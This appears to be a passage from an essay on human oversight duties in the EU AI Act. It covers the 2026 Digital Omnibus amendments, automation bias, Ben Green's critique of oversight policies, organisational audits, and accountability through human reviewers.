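The Act also requires competence but not virtue. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The ability to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and the duties about understanding it give them epistemic access. Training and support may help with self-control, but nothing in Articles 4, 14 or 26 requires an overseer to have fitting intentions. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it favours people of colour could be competent, trained and fully authorised. Discrimination law forbids his conduct but doesn't require the university to find someone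 with a better character.

It is sensible for lawmakers to regulate training and equipment but stop short of regulating character. An inspector can check whether a hospital trained its radiologists and whether the override button works, but has no comparable way to check whether the radiologists are wise. A government with the power to judge its citizens' characters could also easily abuse that power.

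In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify a different weakness. The provider decides most of the technical measures for oversight, but the deployer knows far more about where people will use the system. A company might design a tool's warnings for a quiet reading room, and a hospital might then install it in a crowded emergency department. The Act lets providers collect information from deployers after a sale. Corrêa and colleagues think the two should also cooperate before the deployer first uses the system, which the Act does not require.

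### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act before Articles 14 and 26 had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the wording of both articles but rewrote Article 4.

Under the old Article 4, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission first proposed to remove the duty from organisations and give the task to itself and the member states. Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that the European Parliament and the data protection authorities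 resisted this, while the Council, which represents national governments, supported the Commission.

The European Union says it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. That is a fair point for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. But the old duty already took account of the context of use, and the new one makes it easier to comply by holding a course that teaches nothing. Skitka's lesson about automation errors worked better than an order to check, so the content of a course matters more than proof that a company held one.

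The Commission has given some guidance on the new wording. Its example, reported in Talent24h's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, is a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts. The company has to tell those employees about specific risks, including hallucinations. The duty can extend to contractors, but it doesn't require a certificate or a special AI officer. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026, with penalties that vary from country to country.

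The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The technical standards for complying with these duties were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are still missing.

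The delay covers the whole of Article 26, including its rules on the people who oversee high-risk systems. Until the new dates, the AI Act does not oblige a hospital or an employer to give that oversight to someone competent. A system already on the market at the relevant date stays exempt after that date unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a scan tool in July 2028 might therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26 to train the radiologists who check it.

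Makers of regulated products may get a further concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, because product law already gives equal protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so even if it exempted the scan tool's maker from part of Article 14, the hospital would still need competent overseers.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands. People who think the Act demands too little object to the delay because the postponed duties protect nobody until they apply. The extra time will be useful only if somebody uses it to work out what effective oversight requires.

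### Whether a law can forbid a bias

Article 14 names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They ask what a legal duty concerning a bias can achieve, who has that duty, and how anyone could prove a breach.

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require overseers to be free of it. Awareness may not help much. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that one warning message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual doesn't satisfy the law, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, providers should take measures that make the bias less likely and find out whether those measures work.

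Assigning the duty is difficult because the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions. The hospital, as deployer, decides how many scans each radiologist reads, how much training she gets and whether anyone discusses her mistakes with her. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that we should read the two articles together, so that "necessary competence, training and support" in Article 26 includes whatever the deployer can do about the bias. This seems the better reading, since a warning on the screen cannot make up for a schedule that leaves ten seconds per scan. Courts have not had to decide the point, because the duties do not apply yet.

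Proving a breach would be harder still. A patient who sues will usually complain about one decision, but even a careful radiologist sometimes accepts a wrong score. Suppose careful radiologists accept 20% of wrong scores and biased ones accept 60%, and we initially think a certain radiologist is equally likely to be either. If she accepts one wrong score, the chance that she is biased rises only to 75%. If the hospital's records show that she accepted six of the ten wrong scores she saw, it rises to about 98%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a court would need a series of decisions, and why the records the Act requires could be valuable. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions. An expert might notice from the time stamps, for example, that an overseer approved hundreds of decisions within a few seconds each.

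Even a long record is useless if nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider says its system will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably think the selection was fair, and courts applying EU discrimination law have tended to look at the context more than at a fixed percentage. If people cannot agree whether the list was unfair, they cannot establish that bias made the overseer accept it.

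A law that singles out automation bias could also make overseers too suspicious of the system. A provider worried about fines might add so many warnings that radiologists start to reject correct scores, and overseers who are too suspicious can add more errors than they remove. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human error to transferring power to machines. That preference is easier to defend for a judge deciding on a prison sentence than for a doctor looking for a bleed.

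They also find a gap in the rules about which systems are high-risk. A provider can exempt some systems by judging for itself that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But automation bias can lead people to defer to a system that is only meant to support their decision, so that the system effectively makes it. Article 14 would then not apply to the system, on the assumption that people were using their own judgement.

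Their main proposal is that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering every relevant bias and binding both providers and deployers. This would let the rules improve as psychologists learn more. In 2025 they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. The Omnibus amended it within a year but left Article 14 unchanged, so the standards are still the most promising place for the change.

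### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such improvements would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human involvement.

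Green argues first that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often fail to notice errors. He argues second that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. For example, a benefits office might buy an inaccurate program for detecting fraud and answer critics by saying that an official reviews every case. If an innocent family then loses its income, the office and the supplier can both blame the official, even if the official had only four minutes to look at the file.

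He wants the agency to bear the burden of proof before it adopts the system. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The first objection is too strong as a general rule. Since Green wrote, cardiologists have caught most of an AI system's serious hallucinations, and people reviewing debt cases have caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But these results make his proposal more attractive, because testing in advance would show which tasks people can oversee. An agency could keep its overseers if they passed the test, and would otherwise have to find a better system or do without one.

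The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, but Article 14 does not call for a trial with real overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard", but because of the cost they expect little enthusiasm for requiring it everywhere. One answer would be to test each common arrangement once and share the results. If a trial showed that radiologists with one minute per scan miss most of a tool's errors, every hospital that used the tool could learn from it.

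### Laws aimed at organisations

Other laws and proposals apply mainly to the company rather than the individual overseer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, a statute can require audits of companies that would never have volunteered. An auditor can also examine things that no single overseer sees, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it promised.

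Two California bills deal with the people who check AI systems. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would provide some oversight of AI auditors by making them enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, also in its 2025 version, would let the state designate private bodies to certify that AI models meet safety standards. An early draft gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This would strongly encourage developers to seek certification, but also to seek it from the most lenient body, so the scheme's success would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

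The EU also sets expectations for organisations through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. It includes a commitment on who is responsible for managing serious risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, explains how to interpret this commitment. A company that follows the code must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. It must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power the work requires.

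The same commitment comes closer to addressing character than anything in Articles 4, 14 or 26. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and take measures to ensure that the people responsible approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. That is something like practical wisdom, but only the company has a duty here, and an employee who lacks this quality does not break the code. As with awareness of bias, the difficulty is that a company can hold workshops on risk culture and still promote the managers who launch fastest. Regulators could learn more from how the company treated the last employee who asked for a delay than from its workshops.

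All these measures change the conditions people work under, and leave individual judgement to the company. They can't replace the person overseeing a particular case. An annual audit may reveal that a hospital's tool has become less accurate, but only after patients whose bleeds it missed have gone home.

### Keeping somebody answerable

The best defence of oversight duties does not depend on accuracy. Even if a program and an official are equally good at deciding who should receive a benefit, and having the official check the program's decisions does not change the number of mistakes, there may still be good reasons to keep her checking them.

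Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons for keeping people involved in decisions. The first is that a person or an organisation can be made to explain a decision and answer for it. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe compensation, and the prospect of punishment does not deter it. The second is that people can respond to circumstances the system has no data on. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or is looking after siblings, and gives the student more time. A program that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised the student.

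An organisation can be accountable without a human overseer. If a fully automatic system wrongly refuses a loan, the customer can sue the bank. Accountability alone therefore doesn't justify making a person approve every decision. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and most people who lose a benefit need someone who can review their case soon.

Appeals may also be a better use of the official's time. Suppose she has two minutes to check each of 1,000 applications, about 33 hours in total. If she hears only appeals, and there are 60, she can spend over half an hour on each. She will also hear from the applicants, who know things that are not in the file. But appeals don't help people who are too ill, frightened or badly informed to complain, or a patient who never learns that the tool missed something. For them, somebody has to check before the harm occurs.

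EU data protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test was whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. For example, a loan decision would still count as automated if a trained loan officer had full authority to depart from the score but always followed it.

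According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Court held in an earlier case about airline passenger data that member states must provide "clear and precise rules" to guide and support the officers who review a computer's matches before the authorities act on them. The Court wanted a person to look at each match, but it did not want passengers' rights to depend on that person's judgement alone.

The defence from accountability fails if the person who answers for a decision could not have changed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Corrêa and colleagues see this risk in the AI Act, because it covers technical measures in much more detail than how the deployer should organise oversight. They describe the appointed overseers as the last and weakest link, and argue that deployers should define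 and test the overseers' tasks before assigning them. A hospital can fairly hold a radiologist responsible for carelessness if it has checked that its radiologists can catch the tool's mistakes in the time they have. If it has never checked, the manager who set the schedule should be the first to explain a missed bleed.
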